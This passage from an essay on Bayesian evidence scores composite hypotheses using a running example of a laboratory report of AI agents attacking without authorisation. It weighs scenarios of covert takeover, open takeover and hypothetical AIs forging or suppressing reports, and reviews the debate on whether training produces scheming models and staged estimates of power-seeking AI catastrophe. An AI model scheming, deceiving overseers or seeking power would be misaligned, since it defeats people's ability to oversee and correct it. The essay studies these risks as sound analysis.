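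When the p-value is 5%, someone who starts at even odds and chooses the weights least favorable to the null still gives the null a probability of 13%. With the weights in the third row, the probability is at least 29%. Many researchers therefore overstate the evidence when they read a p-value of 5% as strong evidence against the null, or even as a 5% probability that it is true. *Testing Precise Hypotheses* (Berger and Delampady, 1987) gives similar limits for normal and binomial data, and *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) gives one that depends only on the p-value.

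These are upper limits on the evidence for an effect, so a researcher can't use them to show that the evidence is strong. Berger and Sellke admit that even if the limit leaves the null with only a small probability, the null's actual probability may be large. John Pratt (1987), in a *Comment* on their paper, adds that the extreme weights depend on the data, since they favour whichever effect the experiment found. Real opinions formed before the experiment will often be far from these weights. The ratio of 8 in the AI example has the same weakness, since it needs weights chosen to fit the laboratory's report.

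According to Pratt, discrediting a null requires something like a minimum weight on the alternatives that fit the data best. In the AI example, if readers agree only on a minimum weight for open takeover, it must be at least 83% of the catastrophe bundle to guarantee that the report counts as evidence for catastrophe. That is a high minimum, but a lower one is enough if readers also agree to limit the weight of "faults seen and fixed".

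### Spreading the weights ever wider

Changing the weights can raise the Bayes factor for an effect only up to a limit, but can lower it arbitrarily close to zero. A bundle that covers every possible effect includes some so large that the data would be practically impossible under them, and the more weight these get, the lower the bundle's average likelihood.

In *Understanding Bayes*, a series on his statistics blog, Etz gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60 times in 100 flips. He compares a fair coin with a bundle of 21 coins, whose chances of heads are 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. The 60% coin makes the result 7.5 times as probable as a fair coin does. But with equal weights, the bundle's Bayes factor is only 0.87, slightly in favour of "fair", because sixteen of the 21 coins contribute almost nothing. Restricting the bundle to the other five, from 50% to 70%, would raise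 the ratio to about 3.6.

If the possible values have no upper limit, the spread can keep growing. The next table gives the Bayes factor for "some effect" when the result is three standard errors from zero, which usually counts as strong evidence. The weights follow a normal curve centred on zero, and the spread is its standard deviation.

| Spread of the weights, in standard errors | Bayes factor for "some effect" |
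|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 10 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |

The best single scenario has a ratio of 90 throughout. Once the weights are spread widely, spreading them ten times wider makes the Bayes factor about ten times smaller. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that the Bayes factor for the alternative tends to zero as the spread grows, whatever the data are.

This is one form of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) traces its history. Harold Jeffreys noticed in the 1930s that p-values and Bayes factors depend differently on sample size, and in 1957 Dennis Lindley showed how extreme the conflict could become. Maurice Bartlett soon pointed out that Lindley had left out the width of the range over which he spread the weights. Widening that range increases the Bayes factor in favour of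 the null proportionally, an effect some writers call Bartlett's paradox.

Lindley's version keeps the weights fixed and increases the sample. The standard error shrinks, so the same weights cover more standard errors. Berger and Sellke calculate the null's final probability for someone who starts at even odds and sees a p-value of exactly 5%. With a particular normal curve for the weights, that probability is 35% after one observation, 52% after 50 and 82% after 1,000. A researcher who looked only at the p-value would think the evidence against the null was equally strong each time.

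Collecting more data usually makes the weights matter less when the aim is to estimate the size of an effect, but Cousins notes that a Bayes factor continues to depend directly on the spread even in very large samples. He thinks this surprises people partly because textbooks often introduce the Bayes factor as the number that updates the prior odds, which suggests that everything subjective is in the odds. Particle physicists have to take the problem seriously because, when they look for a new force of unknown strength, the range of plausible strengths may be far wider than their measurement error.

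Weights with a very wide spread make a bold prediction that the true effect is far from zero. In the last row of the table, they imply a 99% probability that it is more than ten standard errors from zero, which a result of three standard errors contradicts. The Bayes factor is correct for that prediction, but few people who choose wide weights out of caution mean to make it. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) calls it a common fallacy to treat a wide spread as a modest way to express ignorance, and argues that Bartlett's result is paradoxical only to people who accept that fallacy.

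With a fixed list of AI scenarios, the ratio can't fall below a minimum set by the lowest likelihood on the list. But someone trying to be thorough can keep adding exotic catastrophes under which the laboratory's report would be almost impossible. If these made up 90% of Reader 2's catastrophe bundle, with the other weights scaled down proportionally, the Bayes factor would fall from 2.54 to about 0.25. Reader 2 would then treat the report as fairly strong evidence against catastrophe, even though it fits an open takeover as well as it did before.

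### Agreement without numerical probabilities

The test of direction at the start of this section is a known result in the philosophy of statistics. Robust Bayesians look for conclusions that hold under many different priors. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, ask when evidence favours one bundle over another for every Bayesian who accepts the likelihoods, whatever their priors. They answer that every scenario in the favoured bundle must make the evidence at least as probable as every scenario in the other does, and that no scenario may make the evidence impossible.

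Mayo-Wilson and Saraf then show that much the same condition works for people who have no numerical probabilities. These people judge only that one thing is at least as likely on one supposition as another thing is on another. Their comparisons have to satisfy a few consistency rules, which are weaker than the laws of probability. For example, if A is at least as likely as B, and B is at least as likely as C, then A must be at least as likely as C. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf point out that a lot of good science needs only such comparisons. Antoine Lavoisier, for instance, used no statistics when he judged that his experiments counted against the phlogiston theory of combustion.

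For finite bundles, they prove that the condition is sufficient for all such people to agree. Their proof that it is also necessary relies on an extra assumption, which they believed could be proved but had not yet proved.

This makes the test easier to use in arguments about AI, where few people would defend a likelihood of exactly 0.2. They only need to find the catastrophe scenario that makes the evidence least likely and the good future that makes it most likely, then compare the two. If the evidence is more likely under the catastrophe, it favours catastrophe for everyone who accepts that comparison and the rankings behind it. For the laboratory's report, the comparison is between covert takeover and "faults seen and fixed", and most people would probably say visible misbehaviour is more likely under the second.

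People who disagree about whether a report raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe may still agree on which of two reports is worse news. Suppose a second version of the laboratory's report adds that another AI agent noticed the attack and alerted the staff. The longer version is half as probable as the original in every scenario without catastrophe, and a quarter as probable in every catastrophe scenario. Its Bayes factor is then half the original's, whatever weights a reader gives the scenarios. Reader 1's falls from 0.68 to 0.34, and Reader 2's from 2.54 to 1.27.

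The possible ratios for the two versions overlap widely, running from 0.29 to 8 for the original and from 0.14 to 4 for the longer one. For all Bayesians to agree on which version is stronger evidence, *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* would require the lowest possible ratio for one to exceed the highest for the other. That requirement is stricter than necessary, because each reader applies the same weights to both versions. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf instead compare the scenarios in pairs, one from each bundle. If the original favours the catastrophe scenario over its rival at least as strongly as the longer version does in every pair, everyone will agree that the original is at least as strong evidence for catastrophe. Here it does so twice as strongly in all nine pairs, so both readers should find the longer version less worrying than the original, even though the longer version raises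 Reader 2's probability of catastrophe and lowers Reader 1's.

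## Can a bundle be scored without weights?

Statisticians who distrust priors have tried to compare bundles using likelihoods alone. Some concluded that a bundle should not be scored at all.

### Giving the bundle no score

Under the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking stated in 1965, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports one hypothesis over another. Richard Royall, a statistician who defended the law, proposed calling a ratio of 8 fairly strong evidence and a ratio of 32 strong evidence. He and the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards applied the law mainly to simple hypotheses. Edwards required a statistical hypothesis to assign a definite probability to every possible outcome, which a bundle without weights does not do.

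Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads twice in ten flips. Edwards would say that the flips support a 20% chance of heads over a fair coin by a factor of 6.9, and a 10% chance by 4.4. One can graph this ratio for every chance of heads below 50%, but Edwards would not give a single number for how strongly the flips support the bundle "biased towards tails" over "fair".

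Royall illustrates his reasons with a small clinical trial in his 1997 book, which Zhang (2009) discusses in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*. Doctors gave 17 patients a new treatment, and it succeeded in nine of them. The standard treatment succeeds about 20% of the time, and the doctors wanted to know whether the new one does better. But "better than 20%" is a bundle of many possible success rates. A rate of 50% makes the result 89 times as probable as a rate of 20% does, while a rate of 95% makes it about 3,500 times less probable. Royall pointed out that the odds between two bundles can therefore rise or fall depending on the prior, unless the bundles pass the test of direction from the previous section. Averaging over the rates in a bundle would produce a single number, but it requires a prior, and the choice of prior can be arbitrary.

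He also warned against confusing logic with evidence. "AI catastrophe" is at least as probable as "open takeover" because it includes open takeover. This holds whatever a laboratory reports, so it doesn't show that a report supports one claim more than the other.

For the laboratory's report about its agents, Royall's pairwise approach leaves nine ratios, one for each catastrophe scenario against each scenario without catastrophe.

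| | Alignment easy | Faults seen and fixed | Capabilities stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert takeover | 2 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Open takeover | 8 | 1.14 | 2.67 |
| Gradual loss of control | 4 | 0.57 | 1.33 |

Both readers can accept the whole table, and each can add weights to get their own Bayes factor. Six of the nine ratios favour the catastrophe scenario, but we can't settle the matter by counting them, because counting every pair equally is itself a choice of weights. A follower of Edwards has to say that the evidence alone doesn't settle whether the report supports "AI catastrophe" over its denial.

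Jeffrey Blume, another statistician who defends the law of likelihood, accepted that answer. He argued in 2002 that once the likelihoods are graphed, "no further reduction or summarization of the evidence is necessary". Zhang objects that people who run clinical trials often have to decide whether the data support a specific bundle, such as "the new treatment beats the placebo". Vieland thinks a graph is too unwieldy for general scientific use, especially when the hypotheses involve several unknown quantities.

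Edwards's definition, taken strictly, would rule out all nine ratios as well, because likelihoods such as the 0.8 for open takeover are somebody's judgement.

### Scoring a bundle by its best member

Zhang proposes comparing the member of each bundle that fits the evidence best:

best-member ratio = highest P(E | Sᵢ) / highest P(E | Tⱼ)

In the clinical trial, the best-fitting success rate above 20% is 9/17, or 53%, and the best-fitting rate at or below 20% is 20% itself. Their likelihood ratio is 91, which Zhang counts as strong evidence that the new treatment is better. For the laboratory's report, the best-fitting members are open takeover and "faults seen and fixed", so the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, for every reader. According to *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* (2023), David Bickel independently proposed the same generalisation of the law.

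Zhang derives the direction of the evidence from two axioms:

1. If every member of one bundle makes the evidence more probable than every member of another does, the evidence supports the first bundle over the second. (For infinite bundles, there must also be a gap between the two sets of likelihoods.)
2. If the evidence supports a hypothesis over some rival, it also supports anything that the hypothesis implies over that rival.

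The report is more probable under open takeover than under any of the three scenarios without catastrophe, so by the first axiom it supports open takeover over "no catastrophe". Open takeover implies catastrophe, so by the second axiom the report also supports catastrophe over "no catastrophe". The same two steps work for any pair of bundles whose best members differ. Zhang acknowledges that the axioms give only the direction of the evidence, and that using the ratio to measure its strength is an additional, though natural, choice.

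The second axiom fails if "supports" means "raises the odds of". Reader 1 gives the report a probability of 0.8 under open takeover and 0.50 under "no catastrophe", so the report raises the odds of open takeover against "no catastrophe". But it also lowers Reader 1's odds of catastrophe as a whole. These two results are consistent, because the probability of open takeover rose by less than the probability of covert takeover fell.

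Bickel has reasons for wanting the axiom anyway. Bickel (2012), in *The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses*, derives the ratio from inference to the best explanation, representing each bundle by the member that best explains the data. Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, considers scientists who accept a hypothesis once the evidence for it is strong enough. If they accept "open takeover" on this basis, they should not find the evidence for "catastrophe" too weak to accept. That can happen with Bayes factors but not with best-member ratios.

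Bickel also argues that the best-member ratio is the only measure that avoids such conflicts and equals the change in odds under some prior. But that prior puts all of each bundle's weight on the member that turned out to fit best, so the weights depend on what the report said. The 1.14 is the Bayes factor for someone who was certain that any catastrophe would be an open takeover and that any good future would involve faults that people see and fix, and neither reader believes that. Bickel accepts that the ratio can differ markedly from the change in a person's odds.

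Blume's main objection, as Zhang recounts it, was that a bundle can be scored by the highest, lowest or average likelihood of its members, and nothing singles out one of these methods. Zhang replies that the lowest makes no sense, because a bundle that covers every possibility would then score lower than one of its own members, and that an average relies on information from outside the data. He adds that having several methods is normal in statistics. This reply rules out the lowest likelihood but not the average, and there are other candidates. *From Likelihood to Plausibility* (2013) defines another general measure that also reduces to the likelihood ratio for simple hypotheses. In a later comment, *Likelihood and Composite Hypotheses* (2013), Blume still saw no need to give a bundle a strength of evidence. As Bickel summarises Blume's position, the likelihoods already show which members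 the data support better than others.

### A scenario made to fit the evidence

Suppose someone adds a far-fetched catastrophe to the list, in which a hidden AI has already taken over the laboratory and forges this exact report as the first step of its plan. That scenario makes the report certain, so its likelihood is 1, and the best-member ratio rises from 1.14 to 1/0.7, or about 1.43, however implausible the forgery is.

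Adding the forgery hardly changes a weighted average. If both readers give the forgery a thousandth of the catastrophe bundle's weight and scale down the other weights to make room, Reader 1's Bayes factor rises from 0.680 to 0.681 and Reader 2's from 2.538 to 2.540.

An optimist can likewise imagine a benevolent AI that forges the report to frighten people into being careful, which makes the ratio 1. The ratio would be 1 for any other evidence too, since both sides can always invent a scenario that makes the evidence certain. These scenarios don't have to be on the list, because the catch-alls already contain them. We therefore can't learn anything about AI from the best-member ratio between bundles that include their catch-alls.

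Clinical trials mostly avoid this problem because the statistical model limits what can be in a bundle. Every hypothesis in the bundle "better than 20%" is a fixed success rate, and no success rate makes nine successes in 17 certain. But a looser model limits the bundle less. Vieland notes that the maximised ratio grows with the number of quantities one can adjust to fit the data, which makes it hard to tell how much of the ratio is evidence.

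The method also can't favour a precise hypothesis over a bundle that surrounds it. If a coin lands heads three times in six, a slightly biased coin can come arbitrarily close to predicting those flips as well as a fair coin does, so the best-member ratio for "biased" against "fair" is 1. Any other result gives a higher ratio. For three heads in six, averaging evenly over all possible biases would instead favour the fair coin by a factor of about 2.2. Vieland compares the maximised ratio to a thermometer whose mercury can't go down. Bickel treats this as a defect and tries to repair it by combining a realistic model with a more restricted one.

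### Why the ratio cannot update prior odds

Multiplying prior odds by 1.14 would move both readers from 10% to about 11%, but their own beliefs imply 7% for Reader 1 and 22% for the other. Reader 1's probability would rise when it should fall.

A bundle's highest likelihoods are not probabilities. The laboratory either publishes such a report or doesn't, so the probabilities of the two outcomes given "catastrophe" must sum to one. But the report has a probability of 0.8 before an open takeover, and its absence has a probability of 0.8 before a covert one, so the highest likelihoods sum to 1.6.

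Scoring each bundle by its best member can lead to the absurd result that catastrophe becomes more probable whatever we observe. This happens if we add to the forged-report example another catastrophe, in which a hidden AI suppresses every report of this kind, and leave the scenarios without catastrophe unchanged. If the report appears, the best-member ratio is 1/0.7, or 1.43. If it doesn't, the best rival is easy alignment, which gives the report's absence a probability of 0.9, so the ratio is 1/0.9, or 1.11. Someone who starts at 10% and multiplies their odds by the ratio would end at 14% if the report appears and at 11% if it doesn't. The pessimist made the same error by changing the weights after the fact, but here the method itself changes them, by moving all the weight to whichever scenario fits best.

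Best-member ratios from separate observations can't be multiplied together either, as Vieland points out. Suppose one laboratory publishes a report like this and a second, similar laboratory has nothing to report. Taken separately, the two observations have ratios of 1.14 and 0.89, with a product of 1.02. Taken together, they fit gradual loss of control best among the catastrophes, although it was the best fit for neither observation alone, and the ratio is 1.14. (This assumes that the observations are independent given any one scenario.)

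*Measuring support for a hypothesis about a random parameter* (2011) uses the maximised ratio more modestly, as an upper bound on support. The 6.8 for a p-value of 5% in the previous section was such a bound, but the bound holds only when the rival is a simple hypothesis. Reader 2's Bayes factor of 2.54 is well above 1.14.

### Betting against every member at once

A newer approach measures evidence by how well someone could do betting against a hypothesis, rather than by comparing likelihoods. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes a gambler who pays $1 for a ticket whose payoff depends on the data. The payoff can never be negative, and it must average $1 or less if the hypothesis is true. The e-value is the amount the ticket actually pays, and a large one is evidence against the hypothesis.

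To bet that a coin isn't fair, the gambler could buy a ticket that pays the likelihood ratio of the 5/6 coin to the fair one, which is $4.29 for HHHHHT. If the coin is fair, the ticket pays $1 on average, so it can pay $20 or more at most 5% of the time. Otherwise those payoffs alone would push the average above $1. Even if the gambler reinvests the winnings in further experiments and can stop at any point, the chance of ever turning the first dollar into $20 is still at most 5%.

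A ticket that bets against a bundle has to meet the $1 limit under every member, so the bundle needs no weights. In the AI example, the report has a probability of at most 0.7 in the three scenarios without catastrophe. A ticket against "no catastrophe" can therefore pay $1.43 (1/0.7) if the report appears and nothing if it doesn't, which is the most any valid ticket can pay for this report. A similar ticket against "catastrophe" can pay $1.25 (1/0.8). The same report is therefore weak evidence against both "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe".

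This is consistent, because an e-value measures evidence against one hypothesis without comparing it to another. If fourteen laboratories in a row published such reports, the two tickets would grow to $147 and $23. Since one of the two bundles must be true, we would then have good reason to think that the likelihoods we started with were wrong. A Bayes factor between the two bundles could not reveal this, because it shows only which bundle predicted the reports better.

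But a reader can't use either the $1.43 or the $1.25 to update a 10% probability of catastrophe, and dividing one by the other only gives the best-member ratio again. Chugg and colleagues also warn that a small e-value is generally not evidence for the hypothesis being tested, because the gambler may have bet badly. Two analysts can choose different tickets for the same question. In one common method, universal inference, the analyst takes a weighted average of the likelihoods in the alternative and divides it by the highest likelihood in the bundle being tested. With the readers' weights for catastrophe, this gives 0.49 for Reader 1 and 0.94 for Reader 2. The weights affect how much the ticket pays, but the limit on misleading payoffs holds for any weights.

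That limit depends on conditions that rarely hold in arguments about AI. The gambler has to fix the payoffs before seeing the data, but most people worked out what the Hugging Face attack meant afterwards. The probabilities also have to be right for every member of the bundle. In a clinical trial, the model and experimental design give some assurance of this, but the 0.7 for "faults seen and fixed" is an opinion. If the true figure were 0.95, the $1.43 ticket would pay $1.36 on average and the guarantee would fail. A catch-all is a worse problem, because if "no catastrophe" might include an unlisted future in which the report is certain, no valid ticket can pay more than $1 for the report.

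The guarantee is also about the long run. It limits how often someone who tests many true hypotheses will see a large payoff, but there is only one history in which to see whether AI causes a catastrophe. Even if an analyst kept a good record across many questions, it would not show whether this particular payoff was misleading.

E-values are better suited to claims about a single scenario, especially when the person making the claim has stated the probability. Suppose a developer says that alignment is easy, so reports of unauthorised attacks have at most a 10% chance of appearing after each round of tests. Before each round, the developer could offer a $1 ticket that pays $10 if such a report appears. The bet could be settled without waiting for a catastrophe. A gambler who started with $1 and reinvested the winnings would have $100 after two payouts in a row. The developer would then have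 to explain why, whatever either of them thought about the other five scenarios.

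## Where could the weights come from?

Scores that avoid weights can't update a person's odds of catastrophe, so anyone who wants a Bayes factor needs weights. People can treat all the scenarios as equally probable, ask experts, calculate the weights from a model, or use their own judgement. If a method led everyone to the same weights, the Bayes factor would still contain a prior, but people would have little reason to object to it.

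### Treating every scenario equally

Under the principle of indifference, people should give every possibility the same probability when they have no reason to favour one. For the laboratory's report, equal weights on covert takeover (0.2), open takeover (0.8) and gradual loss of control (0.4) give catastrophe an average of 0.467. But someone could apply the same principle by first dividing the weight equally between takeover and gradual loss of control, then dividing takeover's share equally between covert and open, which gives 0.45. The table gives the average for each way of treating two scenarios as a single case.

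| Scenarios treated as one case | Average probability of the report |
|---|---|
| *Catastrophe* | |
| None | 0.467 |
| Covert and open takeover | 0.45 |
| Open takeover and gradual loss of control | 0.40 |
| Covert takeover and gradual loss of control | 0.55 |
| *No catastrophe* | |
| None | 0.367 |
| Alignment easy, and faults seen and fixed | 0.35 |
| Alignment easy, and capabilities stall | 0.45 |
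| Faults seen and fixed, and capabilities stall | 0.30 |

Gradual loss of control could reasonably be grouped with open takeover, because people could measure the signs of both, or with covert takeover, because neither sets off an alarm. The Bayes factor ranges from 0.89 to 1.83 depending on the groupings, so two people who both use equal weights can disagree about whether the report is good or bad news.

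Adding detail has a similar effect. If a writer describes five versions of open takeover and a reader gives each one the same weight as each of the other two catastrophes, open takeover gains weight only because the writer described it in more detail, and the average rises from 0.467 to 0.66.

### Counting possible goals

A dispute about "scheming", another word for deceptive alignment, involves the same problem. The weight of covert takeover depends largely on the probability that training produces schemers. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, has argued that a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could do well with almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour helps it survive until it can act on that goal. In this sense there are "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to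 produce one.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A neural network that only memorises its training examples can do anything on new ones, while a network that has learned the underlying pattern has to get the new ones right. There are therefore "more" networks that memorise, so training should nearly always produce one. They test this on a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. Among all the functions that fit those examples, the share that would get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute, yet such networks do learn to add.

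The memorising networks also exist in practice. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and no better than chance on new data, and found them close to the networks that ordinary training produces. Ordinary training avoids them, so it is very different from a random draw from all the networks that fit the training data. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the mistake of treating it as one to a creationist argument that counts the possible arrangements of a protein and concludes that evolution could never have found one that works.

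Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference. They say it appears to work for dice only because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, we would expect dice to balance on a corner often. One way to save the principle, which they credit to the philosopher Michael Huemer, is to apply it only to whatever explains everything else. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, we could count goals and ignore the parody, which counts behaviours. Belrose and Pope reply that behaviour comes first and that a "goal" is only a convenient description of it. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

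Carlsmith's reply, posted under their essay, defends a looser version of the argument. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know his tastes, it seems reasonable to give a high probability to a Chinese restaurant. If we then learn that Bob spent another day playing golf, although the town has ten cinemas for every golf course, we shouldn't change our minds much about the restaurant. Carlsmith thinks the parody, like the golf, shows that one count gave the wrong answer but leaves open whether training favours or disfavours schemers.

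Even here the answer depends on what we count. Counting restaurants gives a 91% chance of Chinese food, and counting cuisines gives 33%. Counting restaurants seems more sensible because a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants only if many people eat in them, so the count is evidence about diners' tastes. The number of goals a schemer could have isn't tied in this way to what training tends to produce. Carlsmith concedes that the argument isn't very rigorous. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the essay on unfalsifiable doom, commented that it provides some evidence, though weak, and that putting the probability at 0.1% is far too confident.

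The dispute could make a large difference to the Bayes factor. Reader 1 gave covert takeover 70% of the catastrophe bundle. If Belrose and Pope convinced Reader 1 that scheming practically never happens, Reader 1's prior probability of catastrophe would fall from 10% to about 3%. But the remaining catastrophes are mostly open takeovers, so the Bayes factor for the laboratory's report would rise from 0.68 to 1.33. The report would then raise Reader 1's probability of catastrophe instead of lowering it.

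### Asking experts

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers for something very close to weights. In August 2020, they sent an online survey to 135 people at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, along with some independent researchers, and 75 answered. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability of each of five scenarios and of a sixth option, "other scenarios".

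| Scenario | Description |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world |
| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and humans lose all of theirs |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure rather than what people want, and humans permanently lose some influence |
| War | Developments in AI make a human war possible or much worse |
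| Misuse | People use AI deliberately to cause the catastrophe |

Few respondents divided their probability evenly among the scenarios, although the median answers look nearly even. The medians are between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". Almost two-thirds of respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were 5% or lower and a quarter were 20% or higher.

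On average, answers for "Superintelligence" were 13 percentage points from the mean, and across the six options this figure ranged from 9 to 18. Clarke and colleagues note that if the respondents had belonged to six equal camps, each certain of a different option, the average distance would have been about 28 points. The actual disagreement was therefore between a third and two-thirds of the way to total polarisation. The respondents also weren't confident in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

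The medians can't serve as weights as they stand, because they sum to at most about 80%. We also can't add them to get the weight of a larger group. The medians for the first three scenarios sum to less than 38%, but the median respondent gave those three a combined 50%. The means are between 15% and 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for the rest. They sum to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because respondents were told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

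Whether this spread matters depends on the evidence. Suppose a finding has a probability of 0.2 under "Superintelligence", 0.6 on average under the other catastrophes, and 0.4 if there is no catastrophe. A researcher at the lower quartile gives "Superintelligence" a weight of 5% and gets a Bayes factor of 1.45. One at the upper quartile gives it 20% and gets 1.30, so the middle half of the field would nearly agree. A researcher who gives it 70% gets 0.80 and would count the same finding as evidence against catastrophe.

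Using the survey for a Bayes factor raises further problems. It covered only catastrophes, so it supplies no weights for the ways AI might turn out well, which the other half of the calculation needs. The averaging formula requires non-overlapping scenarios, and Clarke acknowledges that the survey's overlap. The most popular option was a catch-all, and most of the scenarios respondents described under it had never appeared in public. All the respondents worked on AI safety or governance, or had chosen to study those subjects independently.

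The date of the weights also matters, because each piece of evidence changes them. To interpret the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, we would want weights from June 2026. Weights from 2020 leave out what people learned about AI over the next six years, while using weights from a survey held after the attack would count the attack twice. In 2020, 69% of respondents already said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since entering the field.

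### Calculating a weight in stages

We can use the product rule to calculate, step by step, the probability of a scenario that requires several things to happen in order. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for a catastrophe before 2070 in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. These systems can plan, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion.

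Soares gave his own quick estimates for the same six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes feasible to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
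| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

By May 2022, Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to more than 10%.

To turn the 5% into a weight, we divide it by the total probability of an AI catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI or in which misaligned AI does not seek power, so a reader has to estimate those separately. If these other catastrophes have a combined probability of 5%, power-seeking AI has about half of the weight. At 1%, its weight is 84%, and at 15%, it is 26%. The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, put power-seeking AI at 30% and all AI-caused existential catastrophes at 35–40%, which implies a weight of 75–86%.

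These weights are sensitive to small changes in the chain. Carlsmith reports that low and high estimates for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. If other catastrophes are fixed at 5%, a range of 1–40% for power-seeking AI gives it a weight between 17% and 89%. The chain also doesn't separate covert from open takeover. Separating them would require another stage for whether people would see warnings first.

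Staged models are more helpful for the other bundle. Cappelen and Goldstein, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a two-premise argument, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity, and classify the ways humanity could survive. Carlsmith's premises can be used similarly, by asking which premise is the first to fail. If it is the first or second, nobody builds such systems, which resembles a stall. If it is the third, alignment is fairly easy. If it is a later one, people mostly contain the damage or correct the faults. We can calculate the probability that each premise is the first to fail, then divide by the sum of these probabilities to get weights.

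| How catastrophe fails to happen | Weight from Carlsmith's numbers | Weight from Soares's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds such systems (premise 1 or 2 fails) | 51% | 48% |
| Alignment is fairly easy (premise 3 fails) | 33% | 27% |
| The damage stays limited (premise 4, 5 or 6 fails) | 17% | 24% |

(The columns don't sum to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

Carlsmith and Soares disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe but give similar weights to the three ways of avoiding it. Using the earlier likelihoods of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7 for those three ways, the average probability of the laboratory's report is 0.30 with Carlsmith's weights and 0.34 with Soares's. If both used Reader 2's weights for catastrophe, their Bayes factors would be 2.2 and 1.9. Salamon and Rayhawk's advice would work well here, because Carlsmith and Soares could nearly agree on a Bayes factor despite very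 different prior odds.

Nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report also gave numbers for all six premises. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe run from 0.00002% to 65%, but the same calculation gives each of them an average between 0.27 and 0.42. Part of this agreement comes from the method, which sorts their varied reasons for doubt into three categories and treats everything outside power-seeking AI as safe. The agreement also isn't close enough to settle the direction of the Bayes factor for everyone. With Reader 1's weights for catastrophe, the nine Bayes factors would run from 0.81 to 1.26, so some would fall below 1 and others above it.

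### Does the number of stages bias the answer?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's 5% is much too low and blames the method, a problem Yudkowsky had already named in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages and had a 50% chance at each. Yudkowsky points out that once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

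Yudkowsky finds three faults in such estimates. First, people don't fully consider how much they would have learned if the early stages had happened. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the later stages should look easier. Second, people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they prefer moderate probabilities, so adding stages pushes the product towards zero. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* notes that this happens even with high estimates, since five stages at 90% each give 59%, and five at 80% give about a third.

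Soares calculates that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will end up with a probability near one in 2ⁿ for an argument with n stages, which is 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own estimate varied less, from 69% with six premises to 77% with a three-premise version of the argument.

Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and included the three-premise version as a check. He gave its premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which again makes about 5%. He admits that this offers limited protection, since he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his probabilities consistent. He also rewrote the argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, which gave 95%. Soares replies that this list is no check at all, because any one item is enough for survival, so moderate probabilities push the total up. He wants survival written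 as a chain too. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%.

Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive without all three. He thinks some claims do require many separate things to be true, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Other claims don't, and he thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument into the parts it actually has. He agrees that the premises may share a hidden cause, such as civilisation responding incompetently in general, and that a good model would make that cause a separate premise.

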